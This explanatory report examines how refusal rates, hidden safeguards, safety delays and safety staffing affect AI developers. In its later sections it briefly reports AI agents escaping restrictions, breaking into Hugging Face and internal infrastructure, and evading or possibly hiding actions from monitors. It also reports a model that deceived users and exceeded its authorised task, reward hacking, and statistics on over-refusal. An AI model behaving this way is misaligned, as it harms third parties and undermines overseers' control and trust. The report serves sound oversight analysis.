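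In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a series of 18 exchanges with a system that never, occasionally or often refused to answer. Explaining a refusal made people more satisfied with it when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. The refusals cited missing or conflicting information, so the experiment didn't directly test reactions to safety refusals. Reactions to those could be worse if Pasch is right that people dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones.

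Nahar and colleagues also found that participants rated the answers of a system that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. The researchers had looked for a difference because refusing some questions could make a system seem more careful and lead people to trust its other answers more, which might offset the annoyance.

### What a refusal rate costs in votes

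Pasch's figures make it possible to convert a refusal rate into lost votes. Take a model that gives only ordinary answers and gets average results. In 1,000 comparisons it wins 360, loses 330 and ties 310. If it makes ethical refusals on 5% of prompts instead, the expected results are

wins = 950 × 0.36 + 50 × 0.08 = 346

losses = 950 × 0.33 + 50 × 0.51 = 339

Leaving out ties, its win rate falls from 52.2% to 50.5%. Leaderboards often express results as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The model loses about 12 points. The same calculation for the other rates in this section gives:

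| Share of requests refused | Win rate without ties | Elo points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's test) | 52.2% | 0.05 |
| 5% (illustration) | 50.5% | 12 |
| 12.2% (all requests in the defence competition) | 48.1% | 29 |
| 43.8% (system hardening) | 36.7% | 110 |

At 0.02%, nobody could detect the lost votes. At 5%, the loss is real but small, and a modest improvement in the model's other answers would offset it. For a customer who mainly hardens systems, however, the model loses nearly two out of three decided comparisons. A developer could therefore conclude from its overall rating that users barely mind its safeguards while it is losing most of its security customers.

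The two lower rows assume that security students would vote the way Arena visitors do, which nobody has tested. The calculation also assumes the average mix of opposing models in Pasch's data, some of which refused the same prompts, so a developer that refuses requests its rivals answer would do worse than the table suggests. Arena visitors are volunteers who pay nothing, and they were voting on models from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a rough guide to scale, not a sales forecast.

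### Automated judges are kinder to refusals

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, because paying people to compare answers is slow and expensive. In a companion paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same Arena comparisons to two automated judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. Ethical refusals won 31% of the time when GPT-4o judged, 27% when Llama did and 8% when people did.

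Part of that gap arises because the automated judges declare fewer ties overall. With ties excluded, a large gap remains for ethical refusals, which win 14% of comparisons judged by people, 38% of those judged by GPT-4o and 32% of those judged by Llama. The gap nearly disappears for technical refusals, which win 26%, 31% and 27% respectively, while ordinary answers win 51 or 52% with all three. Pasch attributes the difference to the judges' own safety training, which rewarded them for refusing on ethical grounds.

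Pasch doesn't claim that the people judged refusals better than the models did. An automated judge may consider harms to people other than the user, which a voter has little reason to do. But an automated judge is an unreliable guide to how many customers a safeguard will annoy. Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in six reward models, which score answers during training. These models undervalued partial compliance, the form of refusal that people minded least. Training on such scores could produce a model that annoys users more than the developer's safety policy requires.

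### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

In all these studies, people knew that the model had refused. Anthropic briefly tried a safeguard that users were not supposed to notice.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was public from the start. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) listed the subjects that could trigger it: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers).

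The 319-page system card described a further safeguard, which applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. The methods included altering the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal representations while it works. The card said Fable would not fall back to a different model, although news reports generally described the safeguard as a silent downgrade to a weaker one.

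In a passage quoted by thezvi, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send far more than average, which would make the share smaller, but the loss could still have been serious for some of them.

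Researchers found the passage within a day or so, and many objected. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a laboratory worried about AI speeding up AI development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. On 10 June, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then revised the system card to describe the new behaviour.

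The company dropped the secrecy but kept the restriction. It defended this partly on national security grounds and partly by noting that its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models. How much of the restriction was a safety measure is therefore open to dispute. thezvi thinks keeping rivals from using the model is a legitimate aim, but one that could be as much about competition as safety.

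Users learned about the safeguard from Anthropic's own document. Without that document, an affected engineer might have noticed poor answers but, unable to trace them to a safeguard, concluded that Fable was bad at designing training systems. A project that tracks refusals, such as Dai and colleagues', would probably have missed the safeguard too, because the model was still answering.

Disclosure exposed Anthropic to criticism. A developer that hid the safeguard and published nothing might have escaped it, which creates an uncomfortable incentive to stay silent. But the anger was largely about the concealment, and visible fallback for the same requests caused much less trouble. A developer deciding whether to hide a safeguard has to weigh the small, steady annoyance a visible one causes against the chance of a much larger reaction if someone discovers a hidden one.

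### From annoyance to switching

The public backlash and quick apology don't show how many people cancelled a subscription or moved their work to another model. Arena votes don't show this either, because someone can prefer one model's answer and keep using both models.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, try to estimate market shares from user votes. They use data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate a discrete choice model, a statistical description of how people choose among a fixed set of options. In their model, users decide whether to make a risky request and then which language model gives the best response, allowing for the chance that it refuses. Kireyev and Vitorino can then use the estimated preferences to calculate how market shares would change under different refusal policies.

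They find that proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares, but refuse more often than open-source models. Open-source models that would otherwise lose on quality can therefore compete for risky requests by answering them. If every developer had to follow the same policy, proprietary models would lose their disadvantage on these requests and the market could become more concentrated.

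On this account, refusals carry a competitive penalty, mostly for one kind of request. Some of the penalty is intended, since a developer that declines to help with a crime is supposed to lose that user. The result also suggests that large developers could gain commercially from uniform safety rules, which is relevant when judging their calls for such rules. But the shares come from choices on a free comparison site, where nobody pays a subscription, signs a contract or rebuilds software to change supplier, and businesses may also see caution as a reason to buy.

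A survey gives a better picture of how people divide their use among assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of them, Google's Gemini for 25% and Claude for 7%. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% used different main assistants for different tasks.

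Those 43% may not need to leave a service to react to a refusal. A programmer whose security question Claude declines can ask ChatGPT and return to Claude for the next task. Anthropic would lose that request, and perhaps all similar ones, while still counting the programmer as a subscriber. Subscriber and monthly user counts would not show the loss, though usage-based billing would reflect some of it.

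Claude looks more exposed to this than its rivals. It was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close to ChatGPT's 39%, and coding is related to the cybersecurity work where Anthropic's safeguards intervene. People who mainly used Claude were also the most likely to divide their tasks among assistants, at 51%, compared with 38% of those who mainly used Gemini, so they already know of alternatives. Yet respondents who ranked both companies' products for trust put Claude above ChatGPT by 59 to 41. Claude's restrictions had evidently not ruined its reputation, but Zou reports nothing on refusals, so it is unclear whether users trusted Claude because of its caution or despite it.

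Zou asked people to choose between imaginary subscriptions that differed in price and in how the company handled their data. Dividing a feature's effect on people's choices by the effect of one dollar in price gives the feature's value in dollars. Respondents valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations at $11.20 a month. Her survey leaves open how much subscribers would pay to avoid each percentage point of over-refusal. A developer could get a rough estimate by running the same experiment with the share of harmless requests refused as one of the features. The estimate would still rest on stated preferences, which people do not always act on.

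Evidence from real markets is scarce. The best-known example is still DALL·E 2, which had lower adoption than its less restricted rivals, though Leike himself called this only a correlation.

Developers can better measure how refusals affect usage with their own records. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold. Customers whose harmless requests scored just above the threshold should closely resemble those whose harmless requests scored just below it, except that only the first group was blocked. If the blocked customers use the product less than the others over the following month, the safeguard is the likely reason. The comparison covers only borderline requests, and it needs enough of them to distinguish a small effect from chance. A board member could ask for this comparison whenever management claims that a safeguard is driving customers away.

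## Telling a safety delay from an ordinary one

A developer can also delay a model for safety by testing it for longer, pausing its training or holding back the finished version. Users won't notice the delay if they have never heard of the model, so outsiders learn about delays mostly from what the developer announces.

### What outsiders can establish from dates

In July 2025, outsiders could measure a delay against a published release date. A week before OpenAI was due to release an open model, which anyone could download and run, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it indefinitely for more safety tests. He pointed out that nobody can recall such a model after its release. Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, notes that he had already postponed it by a month in June, saying only that the company had achieved something unexpected.

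The delay was public, but the reason for it was less clear. On the day of Altman's second announcement, the head of the open-model team wrote that the model's capabilities were phenomenal and that the team wanted more time to be proud of it in every respect, which could refer to safety work or ordinary improvements. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to keep improving the model, because a Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had just released an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests.

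Without a published planned release date, outsiders can look at the gap between one model and the next. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks later. Outsiders could not tell if it had planned on ten. Some delays never affect a release, so customers would not notice them. IT Brief UK describes how OpenAI halted internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model kept probing for ways around its restrictions, and later restored access under tighter limits.

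Restricted access gives outsiders a firmer date by which a model existed, because some people are already using it, but it doesn't explain why everyone else is waiting. Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026 and promised developers an API soon afterwards, but by early June only a few authorised outside evaluators could use it. 鲍's *再度推迟发布，Meta继续在“AI泥潭”挣扎* cites a Wall Street Journal report that software bugs and missing infrastructure caused the first postponement.

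Outside testers' reports can also help date a model, but they may appear long after the tests. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published findings about OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October 2026 from a review they did earlier that year. To know how long testers had with a model, an outsider needs to know when they received it and when they finished.

### Why the dates don't reveal the cause

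Several teams work towards a release at once, and the last one to finish determines the date. Let P be the date when everything except the safety work is finished, and S the date when the safety work is finished. The product can be released on the later of the two dates, so safety work delays it by S − P if S is later, and not at all otherwise.

Suppose a company plans to launch a product on 1 April. Its engineers fix the last serious bug on 1 July, and its safety team approves the product on 1 September. The launch is five months late, and safety accounts for two of those months. If the engineers had also needed until 1 September, the safety work would have added no delay, although the company could truthfully say that it had spent five months on safety. In both cases outsiders see the same launch date and the same planned date, if they know the planned date.

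Developers also have more reason to announce a safety delay than an ordinary one, because a company may gain some credit for being careful but gains nothing by announcing that its model is weak. In March 2026, The Indian Express' *Meta delays rollout of new AI model after performance concerns* reported that Meta had postponed a model code-named Avocado from March to at least May because it trailed Google's latest model on internal tests. The information came from three unnamed people. Meta's spokesman said that the next model would be good and would show the company's "rapid trajectory". Safety delays are therefore likely to be overrepresented among the delays that developers publicly explain.

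### Shortened testing leaves no gap

Outsiders can't tell from an on-time release whether a developer tested its model thoroughly, because it may have cut safety testing to make up for a delay in training. Suppose a company normally trains a model for 16 weeks and tests it for eight. If training overruns by seven weeks and the company cuts testing to one week, it still releases the model after 24 weeks, as outsiders expect.

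Press reports in April 2025 claimed that OpenAI had cut the time safety testers had to examine new models from months to days. No one could confirm or refute this from OpenAI's release dates. Even an accurate figure for testing time would not by itself show whether testing had become less thorough, because testers can become faster. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a similar speedup in OpenAI's alignment work, from nine months to three. A company might cut testing from months to days by automating it or by skipping most of it. Skipping seems more likely for a cut that large, at least where people do the testing.

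On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do about them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model with "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before deployment, and that "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. These requirements specify a result rather than a length of testing, so a company could claim to meet them after a week of testing or after six months.

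On the same day, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that the head of the Preparedness team, who was responsible for the policy, had left the role weeks earlier without a public announcement. OpenAI said it had spread the team's work across several other teams and put governance under one safety committee. Neither the new policy nor the reorganisation shows how long anyone tested a model. A board member could ask when each group of testers received the model, which version they had, and whether the company changed it afterwards.

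### The delays of 2026

Developers blamed safety for several delays in 2026, but they disclosed them at different stages:

| What the developer held back | When it gave safety as the reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | April, when it announced the model | About two months, until a version with more safeguards |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models | 18 August, after the pause | Two weeks |
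| OpenAI's largest planned training run | 18 August, during the hold | Until 28 August, from an unstated date |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | 25 September, during the pause | 11 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September, before the planned October release | Open-ended |
| Meta's Muse agent | September, at and after its launch | Several months |

Anthropic's case is the most open of these. It announced Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from general release because of its cybersecurity abilities. In June it released Fable 5, which anyone could use. An Anthropic product head said at the time that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fable 5 supports this explanation, because it redirects cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, which makes it somewhat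 less useful to paying customers. A company that only needed time to finish its product would have had little reason to add that restriction. But limiting access also saves computing power, and the dates would be the same if Anthropic had also been short of chips.

OpenAI's summer pause came after AI agents taking one of its cybersecurity tests in July compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down a service used for training.

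Four weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, on the latest models it intended to deploy. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI said its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In *Pacing our model development*, it added that it had not paused all research, all training or any customer-facing products.

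OpenAI's explanations of the pause are not fully consistent. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Fortune linked the pause to the break-in and to the finding that Astra, then an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which OpenAI's policy required a pause. But OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says the company had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out critical capabilities. If the two weeks were over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, the pause began no later than 4 August. The formal finding on Astra therefore can't have started it, though early test results may have contributed.

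OpenAI also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training infrastructure. Both accounts give safety as the reason. The pause is hard to see as an excuse for an unfinished product, because OpenAI had to admit, in explaining it, that it had lost control of its own agents.

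It is much harder to establish how late Astra itself was. OpenAI said on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release "over the past several weeks", but did not give the original date. It did publish test results comparing Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cybersecurity work, compared with 59% for Sol.

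These are OpenAI's own tests, and they compare Astra with an older model. To judge what the delay achieved, an outsider would need Astra's results from before and after those weeks. If Astra had already refused 90% of the requests at the start of August, the extra time would have added very little to that score.

Outsiders learned quickly that training had stopped in the September pause, but they took longer to learn that it had restarted. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, an agent in training got around a block on internet access on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It reported the incident on 25 September and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

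The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October. On 22 October, a rival counting from 20 September could have believed the pause had lasted 32 days, nearly three times its actual length.

Outsiders can check some of the work OpenAI did in those 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released updated versions and a public record of the flaw. The record is good evidence that the security work took place, but not that it needed 11 days or made the systems safe.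 METR and Redwood's review had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause, but for a different reason. The model had been due in October for ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.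 The original report did not name them, so outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge how far the model fell short.

Those faults would also make GPT-6.1 a poor product. A business that gives an agent a long job needs it to follow instructions and report accurately on its work, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it had cared only about sales. But Jain also said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, and Mint describes a choice between making it more persistent and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions. If that is right, OpenAI gave up something customers wanted, and this was at least partly a safety delay. The timing also suggests this, because few companies would choose to announce a missing product the day before their annual developer conference, though developers might have asked about it there anyway.

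Meta's explanation is the hardest to assess. On 8 September, the company launched Muse, an agent that can send emails, make payments and use a person's other apps, and that is separate from the Muse Spark model. *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that a vice president, Vishal Shah, said the company had delayed the release in April to make it more secure. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had postponed Muse by several months for safety and security, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). He offered the delay as an example of how a company can act responsibly on its own, while other developers were calling for the whole industry to slow down, so the delay also supported his side of that debate.

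There is some evidence that Meta did the extra security work. Each Muse agent runs on its own virtual machine, separate from other users' agents, and a second agent monitors what it plans to do and sometimes makes it ask permission. But NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails* gives a fuller list of the requirements Muse had to meet before release, which includes model performance as well as safety, security and privacy. Meta was also behind schedule on Avocado in March and on the Muse Spark API from April to June. If Muse depended on either, it might have been late even without extra security work. Meta hasn't published the dates that would settle this.

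Both safety faults and ordinary ones remained at launch. Employees reported an agent that got around its safeguards and exposed someone's private photos, and another that stopped watching for tickets after about 15 minutes. Meta's chief technology officer kept getting logged out.

More serious reports followed. By November, people had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) described internal posts in which employees said Muse had sent them bank balances that weren't theirs. One employee was surprised by a reminder to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, and a colleague replied that Muse had permission to read notifications by default on Android phones. These problems don't prove that Meta was dishonest about the delay, since a company can miss things even after months of security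 work. But someone chose the default permission, and a long privacy review should have been more likely to catch that than to catch a rare error by the model.

Zuckerberg also argued that alignment and trust would increasingly separate successful AI companies from the rest, because users will reject agents that don't do what they want. If he is right, it will often be hard to classify a delay as either a safety delay or an ordinary one. An outsider can still ask whether the company would have released the product earlier if it had cared only about what customers would notice. For GPT-6.1 and Muse, there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

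### How much a few weeks amount to

Outsiders can judge the size of these delays by comparing them with how fast AI models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. A delay of d days therefore corresponds to 15 × d/365 points of progress at the frontier:

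| Period | Days | Points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's summer pause | 14 | 0.6 |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run, if it began on 20 July | 39 | 1.6 |
| Median time a model holds the lead | 49 | 2.0 |

Epoch scored GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of 17 points. If the lead changes hands about every seven weeks, the typical step from one record-holder to the next is about 2 points, though individual steps vary. The rise therefore equals eight or nine typical steps, while the summer pause amounts to less than a third of a typical step.

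How a delay affects a company's position depends on when its rivals release their models. If a model would have led the index for seven weeks before a rival overtook it, and the rival keeps to its schedule, a two-week delay cuts the lead to five weeks. With a seven-week delay, the model never leads, even though it is just as capable.

A two-week pause in training also doesn't necessarily delay a release by two weeks. OpenAI continued other research during its summer pause and may have made up some of the time. But it could have lost more than two weeks, because in mid-August a significant number of its Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

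Outsiders could not detect delays this short from the index itself. Epoch's score for OpenAI's o1, an older model, differs by 0.4 points between two editions of its tables. That difference equals about ten days of progress at the frontier, and OpenAI's September pause was only a day longer than that.

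## Estimating the computing power and staff spent on safety

Outsiders can compare dates to spot a delayed release, but cuts to safety staff are harder to detect. A developer that moves half its safety researchers to other work may still release its next model on time, with equally good scores on every benchmark. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, so outsiders estimate how much computing power and staff time go to safety from publications, job adverts, team names and employees' remarks. These estimates also depend on what counts as safety work.

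### What counts as safety spending

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. It is hard to say how much of that was safety spending, because the same work made the model more useful to customers, and a company that cared only about sales would have paid for much of it.

A broad definition of safety spending includes all work that makes a model safer. Leike guessed that such work made up 5 to 17% of the combined cost of GPT-3 and InstructGPT. A narrow definition includes only work that the company would not have done for commercial reasons. If a tenth of the work on InstructGPT (an invented proportion) met that definition, the share would fall to between 0.5 and 1.7%. The narrow figure matters more for competition, because rivals have to do the rest anyway to make their models sell. It is also harder to calculate,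 because it requires judging what the company would have done otherwise.

Anthropic did work in April 2026 that is just as hard to classify. For about a month it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models earn rewards. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Some let the model earn rewards without doing the task, and others were broken. Anthropic's experiments suggest that a model that learns to cheat in training can take harmful actions elsewhere, so the repairs made its models safer. They probably also made the models better at the work customers pay for. The month's labour counts as safety spending under the broad definition, though perhaps almost none of it does under the narrow one.

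Security raises a similar question, because protecting a model from theft keeps it from competitors as well as criminals. Leike also separates work on today's models from research into controlling much more capable future ones, which he would not charge to the current product. A company could therefore report a low safety cost per model while running a large safety research programme. A board member who asks for a safety budget should ask for both the broad and narrow figures, with a list of what each includes.

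### Publications and job adverts

Published research is the easiest evidence to collect. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted a title as safety work if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a trend in the safety share for each company. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke suggested that someone judging only by current output might rank OpenAI and Anthropic equally.

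The fall at Anthropic may partly reflect where the company publishes. A commenter on the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety papers appear only on its separate *Alignment Science Blog*, which Finke had apparently missed. If, for example, 43 of the 86 posts were about safety and the blog held 40 more safety papers, including them would raise the safety share from 50% to 66%.

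Unpublished capability research is a bigger problem. Another commenter noted that developers rarely publish work that improves their leading models, although DeepMind publishes a lot of other science, which lowers the share of its publications that are about safety. If a company completed 30 safety projects and 200 capability projects, but published all of the safety projects and only ten of the capability projects, safety would make up 75% of its publications and 13% of its research. The company could raise the published share further just by publishing less of its capability research.

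Finke acknowledges that a blog post and an entry in an index of papers can take very different amounts of effort, and that the companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. Even a perfect count of titles would not measure computing power, since one paper may need a few hours on a single chip and another thousands of chips for weeks.

Job adverts show what a company wants to hire for, but not whether it filled the post or was replacing someone who had left. A team of 25 that advertises eight vacancies could be replacing eight people who left or growing to 33. Adverts also don't show internal transfers. In July 2023, OpenAI invited outside applications to its new Superalignment team, which was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. But AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports Leike's comment that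 most of the company's previous alignment team had joined the new one. Adding the new team's headcount to the old one's would therefore count those people twice.

### Team closures and staff moves

A team's name can be a poor guide to what its members do. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. Platformer describes the group's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, used a description from OpenAI that sounds much more like safety research: making systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The website Ftrain quotes a different wording of Ropek's article, which gives the team's job as communicating the mission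 to the public and to OpenAI's employees. If that is right, the closure may not have reduced safety research.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company disbanded in the summer of 2026, was more clearly connected with safety. The team assessed the risks of OpenAI's models and worked on ways to reduce them. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes it as the third safety group the company has dissolved, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

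Closing a team does not necessarily end its work. After OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in 2024, it moved the remaining researchers into its general research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a case for this but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model may have more influence on it, but their managers may also find it easier to give them other tasks, and outsiders no longer have a team to ask about. To tell a reorganisation from a cut, a board member would need to know how many of the researchers were still doing the same work six months later.

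Outsiders can also misread an increase in effort. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers had also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams had paused development of most new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the reallocation in the present tense, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that the company "is seconding" the engineers. Fortune (2026) correctly gave April as the start. According to Anthropic's post, the transfers were temporary, and each team could return to its earlier work once it met strict criteria. Most teams had returned by early summer, so outsiders learned about most of the extra effort only after it was over.

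If all 150 engineers spent three months on the work, it took about 38 engineer-years. A reader who thought the move was permanent would count 150 engineer-years every year, four times as many. Some of the work wasn't safety work under the narrow definition, since customers want a reliable and private service for their own benefit. Customers might have noticed fewer new features that spring, but they had no way of connecting this with security.

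Staff numbers may also become a worse guide to how much safety research a company does as AI systems do more of the work. Anthropic has had Claude devise ways to correct alignment failures, though only for narrower failures than those in its commercial models. A company that relies on such methods could do more safety research with the same staff by using more computing power.

### What employees can report

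Employees can see work that outsiders can't, but few know the whole budget. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete in 2025 that information about safety procedures was so divided up that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or who was working on it. If that was typical, even an honest employee could badly misjudge the company's total safety effort.

Outsiders can check departures more easily, because people usually announce a new job. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI after Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who together led its Superalignment team, resigned in May. Such a list does not show how many replacements the company hired or whether the people who left stopped doing safety work. Leike later co-wrote safety papers at Anthropic, so OpenAI lost an experienced researcher to a rival with no obvious loss to the field.

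### Why even total computing is hard to find

Working out a safety team's share of a company's computing power requires knowing the company's total as well as the team's use. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives the figures Epoch AI could establish for three companies. The figure for OpenAI is an estimate, while those for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, come from documents they published to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

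| Company | Period | Research computing | Estimated share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

A final training run produces the model that a company releases. The rest of the money pays for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the company never releases. Safety spending could be in either category, because a company can do safety research in its experiments and safety training in the final run. The totals are also not fully comparable, because Z.ai's covers computing services it bought from other companies but not the cost of hardware it owned.

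A safety team that used $10 million of computing would account for 0.2% of OpenAI's spending, about 5% of Z.ai's and 7% of MiniMax's. The share is a rough guide to how much priority a company gives safety, while the amount determines which experiments the team can run.

Denain and Wu would like to analyse more companies but lack reliable spending data. They expect stock market listings to help, and Anthropic's prospectus is an obvious place to look. For now, the evidence on other large developers is indirect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) used OpenAI's own figures for the electrical capacity of its data centres. Its estimate for Anthropic relied partly on an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity, and its estimate for DeepMind depended on a guess about how Google divides its chips between AI research and everything else.

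### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. It described this as additional to its existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. Leike, who led the new team with Sutskever, said that 20% was not a small amount.

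The pledge was less precise than it looked. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it would have later. OpenAI pledged the computing to superalignment research, which it expected many teams to contribute to, so the Superalignment team had no clear claim to all of it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team who said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the pledge's four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

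OpenAI's rapid growth would have made any of these commitments look small within two years. Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing power equivalent to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the first figure stands in for what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the pledge would have amounted to these shares of its total computing power:

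| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount in every year | 20% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount in every year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received might also count as secured, which would raise all these figures. Even so, a company that kept the generous version of the promise could have been using little more than 1% of its computing power for the work by the end of 2025.

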